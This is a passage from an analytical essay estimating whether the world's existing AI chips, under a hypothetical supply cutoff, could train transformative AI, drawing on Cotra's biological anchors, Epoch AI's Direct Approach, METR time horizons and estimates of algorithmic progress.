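Under Cotra's distribution, the chips would be enough with a probability of 15 to 40 percent, depending on how fast algorithms have improved, so they would probably fall short even with the fastest progress in the table. Who controls the chips makes less difference. Counting the whole world's chips instead of one developer's adds four to eight percentage points. Using the larger stock of September 2026 adds another two, and using the figures in Epoch AI's summary would subtract three or four at the middle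 rate of algorithmic progress.

Cotra would have limited this conversion, because she thought that algorithms could improve only so much, and least for the anchors that require the least compute. In a passage quoted by Hadshar, she explains that anyone who believes the requirement is already very low should also expect little room to lower it further. She allowed two orders of magnitude of improvement by 2100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and five for the evolution anchor. Progress of 3 times a year would have used up the two orders of magnitude in a little over four years. If her limits are right, the world's chips reach about 25 percent of her probability whichever of the two faster rates is used.

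But these limits were guesses, and she made them when she expected much slower progress. If language models have become 729 times as efficient in six years, a 100-fold limit looks too low for them. That limit could still be right for transformative AI if most of the known improvements help with ordinary language tasks and do little for whatever a transformative model has to learn.

### What existing models have already tested

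Developers had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, when Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the language model PaLM. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the lifetime figure, and neither model has transformed the economy.

This shows that present methods turn computation into ability less efficiently than a growing child does, as Cotra assumed when she added the three orders of magnitude. It does not show that 10²⁴ FLOP could never be enough, since a better learning algorithm might do much more with the same computation.

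The anchors do worse on this test when we also convert Grok 4's training compute into 2020 FLOP. With five years of progress at 3 times a year, the run is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP, and at 6 times a year, to 4 × 10³⁰. Both are well above the lifetime anchor's adjusted median of 10²⁸, and the higher figure is within a factor of three of the short-horizon median.

Cotra excluded amounts of compute that were already affordable in 2020 and spread their probability over higher values. If we also exclude everything up to the compute used for Grok 4, the share of her probability within reach of the world's chips falls from 15 to 9 percent at the slowest rate of progress, from 27 to 17 percent at the middle rate, and from 40 to 25 percent at the fastest. The gap between the rates narrows because faster progress raises the limit of what the chips can reach, but also means that developers have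 already tried more of the range without success.

A cut this sharp probably excludes too much. One model that falls short doesn't prove that every model of the same size would, because its developers may have chosen the wrong data or tasks. The economy also takes years to absorb a new technology. Cotra had similar doubts. She completely ruled out only requirements smaller than AlphaStar's training run, about 10²³ FLOP, and applied a gradual reduction from there up to 10²⁷. A fair estimate would lie between the two sets of shares.

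### How many operations a brain performs

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing speed largely from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. The dispute is mostly about how many operations it takes to imitate each signal. If one is enough, matching the brain may take only 10¹³ FLOP/s. If it takes a hundred, because a synapse does more than pass on a number, the requirement may be as high as 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the upper end of Carlsmith's range for this method.

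In the neural network anchors, a tenfold error in this estimate changes the training requirement by a factor of about 60, because a model that performs ten times as many operations also has ten times as many parameters and therefore needs about six times as much data. Across Carlsmith's range, the requirement varies by about seven orders of magnitude. At the low end, a short-horizon model would need about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could supply on its own. At the high end, it would need about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, far more than all the world's chips could provide even with the fastest progress in the table.

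Cotra's distributions already include this uncertainty, which is one reason they are so wide. Doubts about 10¹⁵ should therefore change the shares only for someone who has reason to think the figure is too high or too low.

Ahuja and Schmidt make a more basic objection in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). They find it strange to convert FLOP into intelligence at all. Cotra's best defence is a rough check against animals. By her method, the models of 2020 should have been well below a mouse in ability and only somewhat above a bee, and she saw nothing in their behaviour that clearly contradicted this. But comparing a language model with a bee is hard, so the check can't detect even an error of a few orders of magnitude.

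### Seconds or years of experience

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She argues that it could be long because a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as quickly as a person does in order to automate science or most office work. She doubts that researchers can write such a learning algorithm by hand, so they would probably have to train a model to be a good learner. They would then have to test how well each version learns, which takes months for a hard skill. Natural selection seems to have produced the human ability to learn in a similar way, with each trial lasting about a lifetime.

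Developers have several ways to train a model for long tasks without waiting for each task to finish. A human supervisor can judge each step right after the model takes it, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth without waiting to see the effect on the teeth. Developers can also break a long task into short steps and train on those. Some skills learned on short problems also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program trained on the video game Dota with a horizon of only about two minutes, but it beat people in games that lasted about 20 minutes because its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

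A transformative model would presumably need a mixture of short and long examples, and small changes in the mixture have large effects on the compute required. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the examples tests skills that take a second, the same share of the remainder tests skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and more than four years if it is 20 percent, which makes the training run about 150,000 times as large.

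Alexander thinks experience since 2020 has narrowed the range. AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, without being transformative, so he considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out. A horizon of years also seems too long to him, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year, so he is left with the medium-horizon anchor.

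Alexander's argument against short horizons confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do with the amount of experience it needed before its trainers could tell whether a change had helped. If a model trained mostly on predicting words and solving short problems can complete tasks that take people hours, then its training on short problems has carried over to long tasks, as the short-horizon anchor requires. The evidence he cites may therefore support that anchor.

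He also observes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's results, because the anchors above and below it roughly cancel out. Using this anchor alone also changes the comparison with the ceiling only slightly. With progress of 3 times a year, about 22 percent of the medium-horizon distribution lies below what the world's chips could do, compared with 27 percent for all the anchors together.

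### Rerunning evolution

Critics' estimates for the evolution anchor differ by almost twenty orders of magnitude. Most of the critics think Cotra left something out. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the world animals lived in. Ahuja and Schmidt list Nuño Sempere's estimate of the extra compute, which runs from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and leaves the total at about 10⁴¹. They also list another critic's figure of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Ege Erdil raises another problem, which could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the Earth may have been unusually lucky, and a typical attempt might take far longer.

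There are also good reasons to go lower. Natural selection was wasteful: populations were enormous, and survival depended heavily on luck. Cotra points out that AlphaStar's entire training run equaled less than a second of evolution by her count, yet the program could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, would reduce the anchor's weight from 10 to 3 percent because evolution is so inefficient. In their own calculation, Ahuja and Schmidt start from the sunlight that reached the Earth and estimate how much computation a body could get out of that energy. They arrive at an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰, only a factor of five below Cotra's figure.

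This disagreement barely changes the effect of a chip cutoff. Even after the most generous conversion, the ceiling is more than seven orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹, so the requirement would be out of reach whether the true figure is 10⁴⁰ or 10⁶⁰. Cutting the anchor's weight to 3 percent, as Hobbhahn suggests, and redistributing the rest would raise the world's 27 percent to about 29 percent.

### Algorithms that could run on a few chips

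Anyone who thinks that researchers could discover how the brain learns has a much stronger reason to dismiss the ceiling. At 30 percent utilisation, two H100s perform about as many operations per second as Cotra's estimate for a brain. A thousand H100s would take about 20 days to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human childhood and early adulthood. With an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a child, a small company could train a model of human ability on one forty-thousandth of the chips sold by September 2026. A cutoff would then be irrelevant, and even the hardwired pause, which would also retire older chips, would fail unless nearly all of those chips were found.

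The brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible, but not that people can find the algorithm. Cotra thought it unlikely that anyone would find it within a few years. The standard method of training neural networks is decades old and has not become dramatically better at learning from little data. Evolution may also have given babies a sense of how objects move or how language is put together, which researchers would have to rediscover. That might take a great many experiments, so finding an algorithm that needs few chips to run could still require a lot of them.

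The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related objection to the anchors. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, and he thought people would work hard to find one if the existing approach was going to take decades. Alexander writes that no such shift has occurred as of 2026. That is weak evidence about what would happen under a freeze, because developers with a steady supply of better chips have had little reason to look for a new paradigm, and a cutoff would give thousands of researchers a strong one.

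None of the shares in the table properly accounts for this possibility. Cotra gives the lifetime anchor only 5 percent, and even that anchor's median is 10,000 times the compute a brain uses. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of finding a brain-like algorithm in the next ten years should accept roughly the same chance that a ten-year cutoff fails, whatever the size of the chip stock.

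### Revisions of the requirement

Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the anchors as a way to set bounds. Training a single enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the compute it takes is a kind of upper limit, and other routes may need less. Cotra's own revision was toward lower compute requirements.

In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she now thought less capable models would be enough. She had originally imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could develop the rest. A model for one field can be smaller, and its training horizon can be short because programming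 gives quick feedback. She also no longer thought that the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main argument for long horizons.

These changes lower the training requirement itself. Suppose we move the long-horizon anchor's entire 15 percent weight to the short-horizon anchor. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the probability that the world's chips could meet the requirement rises from 27 to about 35 percent.

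Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates the compute needed for partial as well as full automation. Its central estimate for a system that can perform all tasks is about 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s, which is above the middle of Cotra's range. A system that can perform 20 percent of those tasks would need 10,000 times less, or about 10³² FLOP. If algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, the world's chips could provide close to the compute needed for partial automation, but far less than full automation requires.

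Davidson's model takes a median of only three years to cross those four orders of magnitude, but that includes rising investment, which could no longer buy new chips under a cutoff. If developers had just reached 20 percent automation when the supply stopped, and the existing stock had 200-fold headroom left, the chips would cover a little over two of the four orders of magnitude. Algorithms would have to provide the rest, which would take between three and four years at a threefold improvement per year. Using the whole headroom would also require a single run on all the world's chips.

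### Why faster growth leaves the requirement unchanged

The most serious error in Cotra's forecast was about the growth of effective compute. John Crox reviewed Davidson's model in 2025 using data that Epoch AI had collected since the original reports, and most of his corrections also apply to Cotra. According to Alexander's account of the review, effective compute had grown about 10.7 times a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6 times. (Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute alone, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.) Their forecasts were close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithmic progress. Cotra based her estimate of that progress mainly on one study of image recognition, then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than the study found. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of her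 model than on any other.

With the new growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 instead of 2043, although the amount of compute needed with 2020 algorithms is unchanged. The anchors determine how far developers are from the requirement, and growth rates determine how quickly they cover that distance. Half of Cotra's probability lies below roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Covering that distance takes nearly 22 years if compute grows 3.6 times a year, but less than 12 if it grows 10.7 times a year.

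Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute showed the same effect in the other direction. They kept Cotra's anchors but replaced her inputs for chip prices, spending and algorithms with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Her own inputs had given a probability of about 46 percent that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050. Inputs from the tournament's superforecasters, people with an excellent record of past predictions, gave 35 percent by 2070.

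Errors about algorithmic progress matter more after a cutoff than before it, while errors about chip prices and spending hardly matter. If the world's chips could keep supporting runs of 10²⁹ FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year from its 2020 level, such a run would be equivalent to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms in about 2033. If efficiency grew 6-fold a year, that would happen in 2028, and at the 1.3-fold yearly growth that Cotra expected, it would not happen until the 2070s.

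## Training compute requirements from benchmark extrapolation

Cotra's anchors are hard to test because they only predict the compute for a finished transformative model. Other researchers extrapolate from the performance of existing models, measured by either how accurately language models predict text or the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. Both methods still require a guess about how good a transformative system would need to be, and that guess can change the compute estimate by many orders of magnitude.

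### The Direct Approach

A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Its loss measures how much the actual next token surprises it on average. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the loss follows a simple formula, or scaling law, which they used to train a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the surprise that remains even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose. The other two terms measure how far the model falls short of that predictor, and they shrink as developers add parameters and data.

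Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, worked out what this gap means for a reader. They imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, and the average amount per token is the gap between the loss and E. A smaller gap means that the judge has to read more. For a judge who wants to be 90 percent sure, their theory gives roughly

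tokens needed = slowdown × 1.76 ÷ (loss − E)

The slowdown is 1 for an ideal judge who notices every clue. Human experts miss most clues, and the median guess for their slowdown in a poll of Epoch AI's staff was 53. Chinchilla's gap is about 0.23, so an ideal judge could identify its writing after about 8 tokens and a human expert after about 400 tokens (about 300 words).

The method infers a model's ability from its text by assuming that the model is at least as competent as the people it can't be told apart from. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can recognise as a program only after 250 moves. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster.

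Epoch AI chose writing scientific papers as the task to represent transformative AI. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens, but the staff's guesses for the length a model would have to sustain ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000, or 50 times what Chinchilla can sustain. With the best split between parameters and data, this length grows only as the 0.154th power of compute, so text ten times as long requires about three million times the compute. Chinchilla's training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and reaching 21,000 tokens would take about 10³⁵ FLOP.

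This figure is very sensitive to the guesses. If 5,600 tokens were enough, the requirement would drop to about 10³¹ FLOP. If human judges were only 10 times slower than an ideal one, it would rise to nearly 10⁴⁰, because a sharper judge is harder to fool. Combining the two ranges gives a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments to reduce this uncertainty, such as showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them for quick and accurate verdicts. They also suggested applying the method to chess and Go, where the compute that programs needed is already known.

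#### Why it is an upper bound

Imitating people perfectly is harder than matching their ability. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player while making moves no human would choose. Developers may also find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. Epoch AI therefore treats its estimate of training compute as a soft upper bound, probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if the current type of model stays dominant.

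To turn the bound into an estimate, Epoch AI moved each requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied each requirement's distance from that figure, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. This moved the middle of the distribution from 10³⁵ to about 10³² FLOP and reduced the standard deviation to about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also reduced the probability of low requirements because runs of 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

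The bound could also be wrong in the other direction, because it assumes that the scaling law holds for another eleven orders of magnitude and that scientific reasoning follows the same law as internet text. For a run of 10³⁵ FLOP, the formula's best split between model size and data also requires several million times the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. People haven't written that much, so developers would need another source of training data however many chips they had.

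#### The ceiling on this distribution

Epoch AI's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2023, so we credit a run in 2026 with three years of algorithmic progress. We estimate the shares in the table in a similar way to those for Cotra's anchors, using the middle and width given above and excluding values below 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Algorithmic progress since 2023 | World stock, in 2023 FLOP | Probability below it | One developer, in 2023 FLOP | Probability below it |
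|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw FLOP) | 1 × 10²⁹ | 21% | 9 × 10²⁷ | 14% |
| 3 times a year | 3 × 10³⁰ | 32% | 2 × 10²⁹ | 23% |
| 6 times a year | 2 × 10³¹ | 39% | 2 × 10³⁰ | 30% |

These shares for the world's chips are close to the 27 and 40 percent under Cotra's anchors at the same rates of progress. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both distributions are so wide that moving the middle by two orders of magnitude changes the result by only about 15 percentage points.

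If we also exclude everything up to the compute of Grok 4, the world's shares fall to 22 and 28 percent. Using the upper bound without Epoch AI's five-sevenths adjustment gives 19 and 24 percent. The chips therefore probably fall short in every version, but the chance that they would be enough is never very small.

Using this method, Epoch AI itself forecast a higher chance of reaching the requirement, 57 percent by 2030. Its forecast allows spending and chip performance to keep rising, which a cutoff would prevent.

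### Time horizons

The nonprofit METR tests AI models on tasks that are closer to doing a job than predicting text is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes METR's method. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve that shows how the system's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The system's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

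A 110-minute time horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long an AI system takes to do them. The system usually finishes several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since looked faster, and METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. But estimates for the newest models are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, notes that the test suite had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times were guesses. When METR added an early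 version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress relevant to AI research is fast but increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that takes judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

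The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human task completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. A systematic error in those completion times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

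### The horizon an automated coder needs

Using this trend requires choosing the horizon at which AI becomes transformative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose a nearer milestone, the automated coder. An AI company with one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. An automated coder would not transform the economy by itself, but it might speed up the research that leads to transformative AI.

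In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one after being impressed by Opus 4.6. The group also estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

The group converts the required horizon into effective compute by extrapolating horizons against effective compute instead of dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) favours a curve that bends upwards, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and a curve that leads to such a system must reach infinity at a finite amount of compute. With a straight exponential and his other assumptions unchanged, Kokotajlo's model forecast the automated coder for 2034, five years later than with the upward-bending curve.

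Kokotajlo was also unsure in 2025 whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) had doubts about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they called these weaknesses huge. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Why a date is not a compute requirement

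On a naive extrapolation of METR's trend, a tenfold longer horizon would require about 23 times the training compute. If horizons double every seven months, they grow tenfold in about 23 months. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so it grows about 23-fold over the same period.

But algorithms also improved during those 23 months and contributed to the progress. Developers with fixed algorithms would need far more than 23 times the compute. The underestimate gets worse when progress speeds up. With a four-month doubling time, the same calculation gives a factor of 6, although the hardware hasn't changed. To judge the effect of a cutoff, we need to separate the contribution of compute from that of algorithms.

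### Horizon growth and compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate them with a small model. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. For algorithmic progress they borrow a standard equation from economics:

rate of change of A ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ

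E is now experiment compute. The exponent k (λ in the original) measures how much research speeds up with additional experiments, and β, unrelated to the β in the scaling law, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at k/β times that of E.

If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's compute, then

horizon growth = slope × (1 + k/β) × compute growth

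The slope is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the slope must have been roughly constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of horizons.

Experiment compute is the only input to research in this model. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this is contestable. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

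AI systems that do research could make a bigger difference. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause and tentatively credited AI use with about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, progress has already started to depend on AI use, which the equation leaves out.

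#### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the slope is constant, then within a family of models that share the same algorithms but differ in size, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

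A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6 percent of the variation within the groups, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9 percent.

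The slope after this adjustment is about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Making the horizon ten times as long takes about 160 times the compute, seven times more than the naive reading of METR's trend suggested. Growth that compute doesn't explain must come from algorithms, which by this estimate improved about 3.5-fold a year, although the 95 percent interval runs from 1.9 to 37.

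#### The delays under a slower spending path

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these forecasts, a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80 percent reliability arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

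The flattening at the top of the lines could mean a longer delay. A version of the model in which the slope declines as compute grows fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicts a delay of seven years instead of two in reaching the one-week horizon.

A cutoff would be harsher than this spending path, in which OpenAI's compute continues to grow. If compute stopped growing entirely, then under the formula horizons would eventually stop growing too. They would keep growing at first because, in the underlying equation, algorithms still improve on constant compute, though at a declining rate.

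### One working month on today's algorithms

The slope lets us compare a horizon directly with the headroom. One working month is 167 hours, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* likens a task of that length to a new hire's first project. Starting from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR considered reliable in May 2026, developers need to multiply the horizon by 10.4. At fixed algorithms,

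10.4^(1 ÷ 0.454) ≈ 175

so the training run would have to be about 175 times as large as the one behind the model with the 16-hour horizon. The answer depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting horizon | Growth needed to reach 167 hours | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end for Opus 4.6) | 32 | 2,000 |
| 12 hours (estimate for Opus 4.6) | 14 | 330 |
| 16 hours (limit of reliable measurement) | 10 | 175 |
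| 66 hours (high end for Opus 4.6) | 2.5 | 8 |

The bottom row may be realistic for late 2026, because two more doublings would turn 16 hours into 64.

The headroom over Grok 4 is about 70-fold for all the chips OpenAI was expected to have by the end of 2026 and about 400-fold for the world's stock in September. If the model with the 16-hour horizon took about as much compute to train as Grok 4, OpenAI's chips would fall short of the 175-fold increase by a factor of 2.5, while the world's would be enough. If it took five times as much, the headroom would shrink to 14-fold and 80-fold, and both stocks would fall short. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, they would close OpenAI's gap in about nine months in the first case and two years in the second.

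Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder, a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) at 80 percent reliability, is much further away. Even starting from 16 hours, which is generous because horizons at 80 percent reliability are shorter than those at 50 percent, the training run would have to be about 40,000 times as large. That is at least 100 times more than the world's chips allow. Kokotajlo had already lowered the compute requirement by a factor of 11 when he reduced the horizon from three years to one. The range he considered possible in 2025, from one month to 100 years, corresponds to nearly seven orders of magnitude of compute.

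### Doubts about the slope

That calculation rests on two model families, Llama and Qwen, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their test decisive. Both families date from 2024 and had much shorter horizons than current models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If some of the Llama and Qwen models' gains fell within that range, the slope at longer horizons is lower than 0.454. A slope of 0.3 would raise the compute multiple for a horizon of one working month from 175 to about 2,500.

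The faster growth in time horizons after 2024 points the other way. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Horizons grew faster as developers began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning and trained models to reason at length before answering. Neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 is such a model, so the measured slope can't reflect the change.

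Suppose horizons double every four months while training compute still grows fivefold a year. With a slope of 0.454, algorithms would have to improve about 20-fold a year to produce that growth. If they instead kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the slope would have to be about 0.72. A horizon of one working month would then take only 26 times the compute of the starting run, which OpenAI's chips could supply if that run was the size of Grok 4. Both explanations fit the same growth in horizons, but they have different implications for a cutoff. If algorithms are improving faster, developers can keep making progress without new chips as long as the research continues. If the slope is steeper, existing chips go further, but more of the recent progress came from adding compute.

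Some of the acceleration may have been temporary. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it quickly without increasing the total much. *METR Time Horizons* projects that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning's share is large. METR's November results don't show a clear slowdown yet. Longer reasoning also raises the compute needed for each answer, which measures of training compute don't include.

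### Benchmarks and real research

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they have clear instructions and a program can usually check the result. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result rather than automatic tests. It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. At the measured slope, work with horizons ten times shorter would need 160 times the compute to reach the same level.

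OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of actual research tasks that take people two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that take four to eight. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of around three hours, well below the 16 hours or more on METR's benchmark. Reaching a horizon of one working month from three hours would take about 7,000 times the compute, which is out of reach even with all the world's chips.

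Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent reliability rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. That period is short, though, and OpenAI's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, so performance on real research is also improving. Success rates range from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon for "research" hides most of this variation, and one badly automated step can delay a whole project.

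### What short forecasts imply about compute

The forecasts with the shortest timelines imply a low compute requirement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning a system that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go without. The forecasting methods include extrapolating AI's research judgment and the share of work that Anthropic has automated.

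The forecast date also implies an upper limit on the compute required. If the largest run was about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026 and runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest at the end of 2027 will be about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than a sixth of what the world's chips could already support in September 2026, and slightly less than OpenAI could support with all the chips it was expected to have by the end of that year. If the forecast is right, the existing chips are enough to train an automated researcher with the algorithms of late 2027. A cutoff could then delay the automated researcher only by slowing the research that produces those algorithms, or by making developers unwilling to commit so many of their chips to one run.

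## Algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips

If the supply of new chips stopped, developers would still have their researchers and plenty of chips for testing new ideas. How much they could gain from better algorithms would depend on how fast algorithms were improving when the supply stopped, and on how much of that speed came from having more chips every year.

### How fast algorithms have been improving

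Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as a remainder. They compare models from different years, work out how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth that more workers and capital don't explain.

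In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and produced the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, which most people round to 3, and about 22,000 times over the whole period.

Another method is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed target. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language, Cunningham and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-2 as the target. Reaching its loss took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

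All these figures leave out what developers do after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning. By one estimate, the switch to models that reason at length was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, although such models also need more compute for every answer. Estimates that include these later stages tend to be higher. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate a rate of 3.5 times a year, and a 2026 estimate by Ho, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is 10 times a year. The rate of 6 times a year in the comparison with Cotra's anchors lies between the two.

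The estimates could also be too high. Developers with the largest training runs often have the best methods too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of scale and methods in historical data. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this may cut Ho's total of 22,000 by about a factor of ten, lowering the annual rate to roughly 2.

Over five years, algorithmic progress of 2 times a year compounds to a factor of 32, and progress of 10 times a year to a factor of 100,000. Over so short a time, algorithmic progress is the most uncertain number in the comparison between the chip stock and the training requirement, apart from the requirement itself.

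#### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in what developers can achieve with the largest training runs, beyond what any existing model can do.

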